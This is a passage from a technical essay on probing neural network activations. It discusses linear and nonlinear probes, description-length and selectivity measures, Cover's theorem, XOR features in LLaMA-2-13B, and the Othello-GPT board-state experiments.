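| One hidden ReLU unit | Takes a weighted sum, then applies ReLU | No |
| The whole MLP | Adds up the outputs of many hidden units | Yes, with two units |
| Unembedding | Takes weighted sums | No |

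### One unit or a whole layer

Ivanova and colleagues based their objection to linear probes on what researchers use probes for. A researcher who only wants to know whether activations predict a variable can use a decoder of any power. To find out whether a layer is closer to a phonetic or a syntactic description of speech, it is better to predict the activations from each description and compare how much of the activity each explains. A researcher planning an intervention has no theoretical reason to restrict the probe. When a researcher is searching for structure, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, so success with a simple form is more interesting.

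A probe needs to imitate the network for only one of Ivanova and colleagues' five goals, which is finding out whether later parts of the network can easily use a variable. Neuroscientists usually choose a linear decoder for this. Ivanova and colleagues accept it as a reasonable proxy in many studies, but note that the branches of real neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, and that the great majority of layer-to-layer maps in language networks are also nonlinear.

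Each hidden unit in an MLP begins with a weighted sum, so a linear probe is a good model of how one unit reads the stream, but it is far too weak to model the whole MLP. Elhage and colleagues say that an MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. A stream with 512 dimensions would then feed an MLP with 2,048 hidden units. That is sixteen times as many as in a probe with 128 hidden units, which many researchers already consider too powerful.

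However, an MLP that takes a and b and writes y to the stream is doing the computation that the probe was supposed to show had already happened. The problem is worse if the reader is all the later layers together, because they can compute everything the network ever works out from the starting vectors. By that standard, the network would represent the board before it had processed a single move. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the same difficulty in the brain, where the processing between two regions counts as decoding for someone studying the earlier region and as encoding for someone studying the later one.

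This is a good reason to prefer the smallest reader, and a single hidden unit is a natural choice because it cannot combine the two bits by itself. For attention scores, however, even the smallest reader can compare the bits, because a head's basic operation is to multiply two weighted sums.

### Decoders as models of a reader

Like DiCarlo and Cox, Kriegeskorte and Douglas favour decoders that a single neuron could implement. But they think a single neuron could also implement some simple nonlinear decoders, so this standard doesn't single out linear ones. One example is a radial basis function, which responds most strongly to inputs near a preferred value. A neuron could apply one to a + b, with a preferred value of 0, and so respond only when the bits differ.

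They warn against treating most decoders as models of brain processing. A decoder typically maps brain activity back to the stimulus, whereas the brain uses that activity to produce behaviour. A probe for the Othello board has much the same limitation, because past moves determine the board, while the network predicts the next move.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues distinguish two ways of understanding a decoder. It can be a statistical tool for measuring how much the neural response reduces uncertainty about a feature, in which case a more flexible decoder is better, provided it doesn't overfit. Or it can be a model of how the brain reads the feature. Researchers then often restrict it to linear functions, assuming that a single downstream neuron or layer could compute them.

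Much of the disagreement over probes comes from confusing measuring information with modelling a reader. There is no reason to ban hidden layers from a probe that measures information, whereas a probe that models a reader should exclude whatever the reader can't do. Requiring that probe to be linear therefore assumes that the reader is linear, which is an empirical claim that could be false. Pohl and colleagues also warn about comparing features under the statistical interpretation, in which a probe measures information. Even if a decoder finds more information about one feature than about another, the response may contain more about the second in a form that the decoder missed.

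Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond linear regression* that a linear decoder is too limited to model how the brain reads its own signals, because real readout is probably nonlinear, and that it can also combine signals that no neuron receives together. For example, a decoder of whole-brain recordings draws on signals from everywhere, which no brain region does. A decoder of orientation from brain scans of V1 can also use large-scale biases across the scan that are unrelated to how neurons compute orientation.

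The objection that a probe reads more of the activations than any single component of the network can is weaker for a transformer's residual stream, because every head and every hidden unit has access to the whole vector. It still has some force, because the probe's weights are fitted to the target variable, while the network's weights are fixed. A direction that works perfectly for the probe may therefore be one that no component reads.

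Ivanova and colleagues recommend replacing the division between linear and nonlinear decoders with a measure of complexity, and they suggest that a simpler mapping makes it more likely that the brain uses a feature. In the earlier paper on artificial networks, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky had noted that nobody had shown systematically that simpler probes are better at finding features with a causal role. Instead of using only linear probes, researchers can design probes that more closely match whatever reads the activations, or they can allow any kind of probe and measure how complex each one is.

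### Copying the network's own component

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose reading of the activations it represents. The principle gives a linear probe for the last layer of a typical classifier, which is a linear map followed by a softmax, and probes of other forms for other components.

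They applied it to syntax in attention heads, the only components of a transformer with access to more than one word at a time. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is attached to the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". Their probe is an attention head with new key and query matrices, which computes attention weights between all pairs of words. It calculates a tree's probability by multiplying the weights along the tree's links and dividing by the total for all possible trees. Training adjusts the two matrices to make the correct trees probable, and the loss gives an estimate of V-information for the family of all such heads.

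English sentences had an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe could extract 28.0 of them (90%) from BERT's seventh layer, 27.7 from ALBERT, a related model, and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It was less successful with an untrained transformer. Pimentel and colleagues also tried a more restricted probe, similar to those in some earlier studies of syntax, that uses the same matrix for keys and queries. It therefore gives "dog" depending on "barked" the same score as "barked" depending on "dog". This probe found at most 23 bits, so its mismatch with the attention head hid about 5 bits that a real head could use.

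Pimentel and colleagues then put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, without any training. None of the heads' weights closely resembled syntax trees. They suggest that several heads may share the work, and they leave open whether BERT uses this information. A probe with the right architecture therefore measures what a component could extract if someone retrained it to do so, which may be very different from what it extracts with its current weights.

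The researcher must still decide which component to copy. In the two-bit example, a copy of the value matrix extracts 0 bits about y, while a copy of the MLP extracts the full bit, and both copies are faithful to the network. If the researcher copies the MLP, the probe is large and nonlinear, so Mitchell's worry that the probe itself did the computation applies fully.

More recent probes use attention without trying to reproduce a component of the network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one that passes the activations at every position through a shared MLP, then uses attention heads to average over positions. Each head has a learned vector q that determines how much weight a position gets and a learned vector v that determines what the position contributes. The score that sets a position's weight is a weighted sum of the MLP's outputs at that position, whereas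 a transformer's own attention head multiplies quantities from two positions. This kind of probe is useful for making accurate predictions from long texts, but it is no closer than an ordinary nonlinear probe to modeling how the network reads its activations.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes rather than choosing one. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep the Pareto frontier, the set of probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They then compare encodings by the area under each one's frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume.

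For example, suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and only two probes are on the frontier, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6, and the other with complexity 0.5 and accuracy 0.9. The area is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.63. If another encoding allowed a probe of complexity 0.2 to reach an accuracy of 0.9, the area would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even though the best accuracy is the same.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the only standard. Judging by accuracy alone amounts to measuring mutual information, which is the same for every encoding that preserves the sentence. A standard based only on simplicity favors one-hot codes, which do best with the simplest linear probes because a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. A dictionary that looks up each English word reaches 86% accuracy on that task. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish,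 one-hot codes and fastText vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity when complexity meant the nuclear norm, a measure of the overall size of a linear probe's weight matrix.

A harder task gave more sensible results. Pimentel and colleagues trained simplified parsers to recover whole dependency trees. They measured the complexity of each kind of parser by how well it could memorise its training data with shuffled answers. The English hypervolumes were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi it scored 0.25, slightly below fastText (0.27) and just above random vectors (0.24).

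The choice of complexity measure is arbitrary. Researchers can use the nuclear norm to compare linear probes with one another, or the memorisation test to compare a linear probe with a network of five hidden layers. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects how much structure a researcher finds. The area also depends on the range of complexity, since extending the range gives more weight to the performance of large probes. The procedure doesn't measure how the network itself reads the variable, and a probe's ability to memorise shuffled answers may have little to do with how hard it would be for an attention head to use that variable.

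### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and complexity in a common unit, the bit. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors but only Alice has the correct labels. Alice has to send the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because labels that it predicts confidently cost very little to send, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so its cost counts too:

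description length = cost of the probe + cost of the labels given the probe.

They calculate this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends Bob the probe's weights directly, and the bits this takes count toward the total. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior, a distribution that gives the probability of different weights, and the number of bits depends on how much the trained weights differ from it. Weights that needn't be precise take fewer bits. Training also removes hidden units that would take more bits to send than they save.

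In the online code, Alice sends a small block of labels without compression, and both of them train the same probe on it, so she never has to send the weights. She uses the probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels. Suppose there are 400 labels with two equally likely values. The first 100 take 100 bits. If the probe then gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the next 100 and 0.99 on the last 200, these take 15 bits and 3 bits, for a total of 118. A probe that learns more slowly, with probabilities of 0.6 and then 0.9, needs about 204 bits. The two probes might be equally accurate after training on all 400 labels, but the online code is longer for the slower one because it needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

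Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with a control task devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The task assigns each word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has to memorise the answers. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
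| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags had a longer code length because they required a much more complex probe. After the variational method removed unnecessary units, the probe's second and third layers had 33 and 49 inputs for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags. Code length was also less sensitive to the random seed, which could reverse the order of the two context layers by accuracy but not by code length.

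Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, and they mostly do. One exception is their comparison of ELMo with a version whose context layers had random weights. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second context layer was slightly shorter with random weights than with trained ones, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, but the online code was longer, at 65 against 55. When two encodings are close, the choice of code can therefore decide which one looks better.

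The variational code also depends on the prior. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can always pick a prior that gives a favoured probe a short description, and Ivanova and colleagues raise a similar concern about mappings that have no natural prior. In the two-bit example, suppose Alice and Bob describe probes in a language that has a short word for multiplication. Then "multiply the first two numbers" is about as short as "read the third number", and the code for (a, b) is hardly longer than the code for (a, b, ab). If their language has only weighted sums and ReLU units, the code for (a, b) is noticeably longer. The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the probe's architecture, starting weights and training method, which make some rules easier to learn than others.

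Description length also measures how hard an encoding is for a probe to learn from scratch. A network's later layers have trained alongside the earlier ones, often on far more data than any probe receives. An encoding that is hard for a new probe to learn could therefore be easy for the network to use, because its later layers have already learned to read it.

### Reading with the network's own weights

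The reader can also take its weights from the network, as well as its form, which again avoids choosing a family. *MicroLens* (2026) describes several such tools, known as lenses. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the network's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an activation vector from a middle layer. It has no weights to train, so it can't learn the task. But it only gives scores for tokens, so it can't directly give the colour of an Othello square, and it relies on the middle layers using the same directions as the last one. The tuned lens removes that requirement by learning a linear map plus a constant for each layer, which brings back some of the freedom of a trained probe.

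The J-lens is meant to account for the skipped layers. It uses their Jacobian, the table of how much each final activation would change after a small change in each activation at the chosen layer, averaged over a large sample of web text. This average is a linear summary of what the later layers do, and it has the same limitation as a linear probe. Suppose the later layers compute y by multiplying a by b. A small change in a changes y by b times as much, and b is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the average effect is zero. The effect of b averages to zero for the same reason. The J-lens would then not detect y, although the later layers compute it correctly every time.

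Patchscopes, which *MicroLens* also lists, avoid this averaging by inserting the activation vector into a run of the network on another prompt. The network's own layers then read the vector, with all their products and hidden units intact. The researcher has to choose the prompt instead of the predictive family. Because the network processes the vector further before it answers, a correct answer doesn't show how much of the computation had already been done when the vector was taken.

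## When a linear probe succeeds without computation by the network

A linear probe's success does not establish that the network has computed the variable being read, even though the probe is too weak to compute something like the product of a and b itself. Nanda draws the natural conclusion from this weakness that the network has already done the computation, but even a weak probe can read a variable that was in the input all along, or fit a set of labels by luck. It can also pick up a by-product of some other computation, or something that tends to accompany the target variable.

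### Variables already present in the input

Training the same kind of probe on the input shows whether the variable was already linearly readable there. In the two-bit example, a linear probe reads the bit a equally well from the input (a, b) and from R2 = (a, b, ab), but it can read the product ab only from R2. A rise in linear readability from the input to a layer therefore indicates computation, whereas a high score at the layer alone does not.

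For a transformer, the comparison has to include the input at every position, because attention can move a variable without computing it. In Othello, for example, players never remove discs from the board, so a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if someone has played there. The starting vector at the tenth position depends only on the tenth move, so it usually can't show whether anyone has played f5. Suppose an attention head averages the starting vectors of all t moves so far. If the vectors for the 60 possible moves are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then some set of weights gives 1 for the f5 vector and 0 for the rest. Applied to the average, these weights give 1/t if someone has played f5 and 0 if nobody has. No game lasts more than 60 moves, so a threshold of 1/120 always separates the two cases.

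A linear probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones, although the network has only taken an average. A linear probe on the sum of the move vectors would do just as well. The colour of a disc is a better test, because whether a move flips the disc depends on which other discs are on the board.

An untrained network is a useful second baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights and trained a linear probe to read parts of speech from the result. The probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first context layer and 96.6% for its second. So a probe could score almost as well without any learned processing of context. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probes current language models as they reason about social situations, and includes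 a baseline that has access only to the words of the scenario. The probes beat this baseline at most layers in the models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

Activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in such a space a flat boundary can separate points that have nothing in common. The information theorist Thomas Cover counted how often this happens. The result is usually called Cover's theorem and dated to 1965, but *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) already gives a proof and credits several earlier authors.

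Take N points in d dimensions and label each one + or −, which allows 2^N labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of this kind, and

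C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A single point has two separable labellings, and repeating the step from there gives the formula.

With 1,024 points in 512 dimensions, the sum contains the first 512 of the 1,024 binomial coefficients for 1,023. All 1,024 coefficients add up to 2^1023, and the list is symmetrical, so the first half adds up to 2^1022. Doubling this gives 2^1023 separable labellings out of 2^1024. If someone labelled the points by tossing a coin, a linear probe would have an even chance of classifying all of them correctly.

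| Points in 512 dimensions | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 512 or fewer | 100% |
| 950 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1% |

A probe's constant term adds one dimension, so the two-bit example has four points in three dimensions. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions are parity and its opposite.

Testing on new inputs removes this kind of luck. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, no probe can average better than 50% accuracy on new points. Cover also considered when the training points leave a new point's label ambiguous, meaning that one separating hyperplane puts the point on the + side and another puts it on the − side. For a randomly chosen separable labelling, this happens with probability C(N, d−1)/C(N, d). With 1,024 training points in 512 dimensions, about 95% of new points are ambiguous,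 and with 10,240 about 5% are. A probe therefore needs many more training examples than dimensions before the data largely determine its boundary.

The geometry of directions can mislead for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues recount how some researchers took perpendicular directions as evidence that a model keeps unrelated concepts apart, until others pointed out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.04, where zero means a right angle.

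Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't help show whether the network computed a variable if the training and test inputs share the feature that lets the probe succeed without that computation. A probe that reads the variable straight from the input will also succeed on new inputs, as will one that relies on a by-product of the network's processing.

### Parity as a by-product

A single ReLU unit is enough to create such a by-product. When a and b are each −1 or +1,

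ReLU(a + b) = ½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab.

The unit ReLU(a + b) is active only when both bits are +1, so a network might well use it to detect that combination. But a linear probe that can read the unit and both bits can also compute their parity, ab, which equals 2 ReLU(a + b) − a − b − 1. Parity is therefore linearly readable even if no later part of the network uses it.

The weights don't have to be well chosen either. For example, a unit with arbitrary weights might compute

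ReLU(0.8a − 0.3b + 0.1) = 0.45 + 0.45a − 0.15b − 0.15ab.

If the stream contains only two bits, a layer of random units will usually make their parity readable. The parity of any one pair is harder to read when the stream contains more variables. In a unit that adds up 100 bits, each single bit has a coefficient of 0.5, but each of the 4,950 pairs has a coefficient of only about 0.04. A probe has to combine many units to pick out one pair, and noise or too little training data may prevent this.

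### Combinations of arbitrary features in language models

In the 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, the AI researcher Samuel Marks tested whether large language models contain such by-products. XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two statements is true, so it is the same as parity for two statements. Rohin Shah, another researcher, had suggested that a model which linearly represents two features will often linearly represent their XOR as well. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to disprove it.

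Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the others. One feature was whether the statement began with "Alice", and another was whether it contained "not". Their XOR has no obvious use. Marks took LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop in layer 14 and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. On the remaining 20%, accuracy for the XOR was perfect or nearly perfect. The same was true for the XOR of every other pair of features Marks tried, including whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed".

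These probes had 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, so by Cover's theorem they could probably have fitted any labelling, and only their held-out scores are informative. Some of those scores were well below 50%, apparently because splitting a small dataset makes the two parts differ in opposite ways. If more than half of the training statements about India happen to be true, more than half of the remaining ones are false. Marks therefore repeated the work with 10,000 inputs. The splitting effect makes probes look worse, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores.

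Marks also shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices and trained new probes. Each single feature was still readable, but the probe for the XOR did no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one feature is present, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases. So random processing was not enough to make the XOR readable in LLaMA-2-13B, and training had made it so.

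Other people found weaker effects. One reader, using an internal model and Amazon reviews, got above 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for their XOR. Others tested Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, and found scores above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. "Arbitrary" is therefore too strong, but the effect in LLaMA-2-13B still needs explaining.

Marks gave the most weight to the idea that a model computes many useful features which happen to correlate with combinations of the two. If a feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

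a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so any direction that stands for "both present" makes the XOR readable. A model that recognises the name Michael Jordan, for instance, has a use for detecting "Michael" and "Jordan" together, but the XOR comes free. One reply proposes interference instead. Attention heads that carry both features have to divide their attention between them, so the encoding of one changes slightly when the other is present. Another suggests that early layers compute many combinations because they can't tell which ones later layers will need. Shah also pointed out that an XOR with "not" might be useful after all, since "not" reverses whether a statement is true.

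A model can't make every combination of its features linearly readable. N features can be combined by XOR in 2^N ways, and another reply proves that reading all of these combinations linearly takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions would therefore be enough for at most 24 features.

A high score also doesn't mean that the combination is prominent. Suppose a and b each vary by ±1 along their own directions, and ab varies by only ±0.05 along a third. If the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.02, a linear probe still reads ab correctly 99.4% of the time. Marks saw something like this in the model. The single features were visible along the six directions in which the activations varied most, but the XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

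This difference in size also affects probes for single features. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the feature a on data where b is always −1. There, ab always equals −a, so the probe uses both directions. If the ab direction is s times as strong as the a direction, the probe's score is proportional to a − s²ab. When b changes to +1, this becomes a(1 − s²), which is zero if s = 1 but barely changes the score if s = 0.05. Marks found that a probe for whether statements are true worked on statements starting with "Bob" after training only on those starting with "Alice", but did not transfer as well from plain statements to negated ones. A held-out test under the same conditions as the training data would not reveal this failure.

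### Variables the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a network encodes a property that doesn't help with its training task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They also trained the same kinds of networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for tense. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

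For a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations, the probes' accuracy was as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in networks trained on the full dataset. The scores were still above chance, and whether tense had varied in the training data still made little difference.

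The last experiment used strings of the letters a, b and c. One string followed from another if both began with the same letter, which is the two-bit problem again. Half the strings then had a c inserted at random. The c had no connection with the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, presumably because they had less room for it.

The probes in these experiments had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the scores don't measure linear readability. But linear probes would have the same problem. One of the networks only added up its word vectors, and probes read tense from it with about 82% accuracy in both conditions. If a property is linearly readable from the word vectors, it can also be linearly readable from their sum.

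Ravichander and colleagues also warn that a probe may have found only something that correlates with the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation vector from the model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a successful vector above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. These probes had therefore found more than position,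 although another correlate could still be responsible.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In one, each word has a fixed random part-of-speech tag. A probe that memorises these tags can still do well on held-out sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

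They tested probes on ELMo's first context layer, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so its success is much weaker evidence about the activations. Cutting it to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, so linear probes can do more by themselves than their defenders sometimes suppose.

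A harder task was to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word was randomly assigned to always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, while a simpler probe that multiplies the vectors of two words reached 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang accept that the more powerful probe may be the better choice here, because the simpler one seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

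Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. The linear probe had almost the same accuracy on ELMo's second context layer (96.6%) as on the untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, compared with 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must be relying more on something else, presumably the part of speech itself. Conditional probing later supported this interpretation.

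Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising. The best possible model for a control task is a lookup table that returns each known word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising words, since that is part of knowing a language. They add that random tags remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same tag.

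Hewitt and Liang noticed that the hidden-layer probe often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. They suspected that the probe was combining signs of plurality with signs of a proper noun, which ELMo itself might not do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe was more accurate overall, so a more selective probe gives the wrong impression more often. This reply is fair if the aim is to measure information, but it doesn't address the concern that the probe, rather than ELMo, combined the signs.

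The two-bit example shows another limit of selectivity. R2 has three numbers, so a linear probe with a constant term has four parameters for only four cases and can fit all 16 possible labellings. Its accuracy is 100% on both parity and any random control, so its selectivity is zero, even though R2 contains the product as a separate number. Low selectivity therefore shows that the probe could have memorised the answers, but not whether it had to.

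*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control score reflects only the probe. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags and about 94% on real ones. That would make it the least selective method compared, though a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the probe alone were responsible for learning random tags, it should learn them equally well from any representation. But random tags are easier to learn from activations that clearly identify words.

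### Selectivity in current language models

Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks, and say high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is acceptable if "encodes" means only that the property is easy to read. The untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity is not evidence that a network has learned to compute anything.

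Finding low selectivity can still prevent a bad inference. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained hidden-layer probes on six language models to predict an object's colour. The right colour was among the probes' ten best guesses at least 82% of the time, but control probes did as well or better on every model. There were only about eight colours, so a probe that had learned which answers were possible could score highly without using any information about the object.

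The size of a selectivity score depends heavily on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed probes through the training of two language models. Selectivity was negative throughout for a word's depth in the sentence's dependency tree and for its distance from the word it depends on, because random labels that stay with a word are easier to read than labels that depend on the rest of the sentence. For another group of tasks, the test items never appeared in the training set, so the control probes did worse than a constant guess, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. In both cases, a single selectivity score is hard to interpret. The change over training is more useful, because control scores hardly moved while selectivity for depth and distance rose steadily, which means the models made these properties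 easier to read as they learned.

### The principle that survives

Nanda's principle is defensible as a claim about a comparison between probes. Suppose a linear probe predicts a variable on new inputs, while linear probes on the complete input and on an untrained copy of the network do much worse. If this result holds when researchers vary the things that usually accompany the variable, it is reasonable to conclude that training led the network to do nonlinear computation that made the variable linearly readable.

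*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports tests of linear probes on small networks that processed sequences. The target was parity, the state of a set of nested brackets, or the result of a series of rearrangements of three objects. The probes scored at least 99.97% on parity and 100% on brackets. Their lowest score was 93.8%, for the rearrangements in a transformer. Control probes, trained on labels from other sequences, scored at chance. A linear probe cannot read parity from the raw bits, so the networks must have computed it.

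The XOR of "Alice" and "not" in LLaMA-2-13B passes much the same test. It is linearly readable after training, but not from the words or from the shuffled network. The trained network therefore produces it, though perhaps only as a side effect of computing something else. Only an intervention could show whether the model uses it.

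## When a linear probe fails on a variable the network uses

A failed linear probe would be good evidence that a network doesn't use a variable if networks always stored the variables they use in linear form. The best-known test of whether they do used Othello-GPT. Linear probes could barely read the colours of the discs from its activations, yet Li and colleagues changed its moves by editing the board position that a nonlinear probe had found in them.

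### The first Othello experiments

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for the untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that open on c4, a quarter of the game tree. On games absent from its training data, this copy's most probable move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

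They then trained probes at each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. The error rates were:

| Probe | Untrained network, all layers | Trained network, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% to 28.9% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% to 26.4% | 1.7% |

On average over a game, about 53% of the squares are occupied. A probe that always told empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colour at random would therefore be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. Both probes had error rates close to this on the untrained network, which is consistent with their detecting which squares were occupied but almost nothing about the colour. The linear probe did only a little better on the trained network, with an error of 20.4%. If it never confused empty and occupied squares, it got the colour right on about 62% of the occupied ones.

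The probe with a hidden layer got nearly every colour right on the trained network. At the seventh layer it was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% in the untrained network.

Both networks should have the same mutual information with the board, so a small nonlinear probe does not simply measure mutual information. The probe's error on the trained network also varied by layer, falling from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rising to 4.6% after the last. The probe was evidently measuring how far the network had got in computing the board state.

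To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then ran the rest of the network from the edited vector. Later layers tended to restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit at each remaining layer. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every missing legal move and every illegal one as an error.

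Over 1,000 test cases, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.23 to 0.22. In another 1,000 cases, no list of legal moves could produce the edited board, and the average fell from 1.76 to 0.18. The edits in those cases can't have worked by changing one list of legal moves into another. Edits made through the linear probes were worse than no edit.

Li and colleagues reasonably concluded from the evidence they had that the network's encoding of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

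### Mine and theirs

Nanda expected networks to store features linearly, but took the successful edits as moderate evidence against this. While looking for interpretable neurons in Othello-GPT, Nanda noticed some that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on d1 together with a black disc on e2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same discs with their colors swapped on even-numbered moves.

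It makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both players to encode whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Swapping the colours of all the discs turns Black's legal moves into White's, so with this encoding a single set of rules covers both players.

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when mp = +1 and white when mp = −1, so reading its colour from m and p is the parity problem. Any weight on m that has the right sign for predicting black on Black's turn has the wrong sign on White's turn.

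Nanda trained one linear probe on Black's turns only and another on White's. Each was almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other's once Nanda flipped its output. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe read both m and p and combined them, which takes only two hidden units.

Nanda and colleagues then tested a single linear probe on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty":

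| Probe and labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
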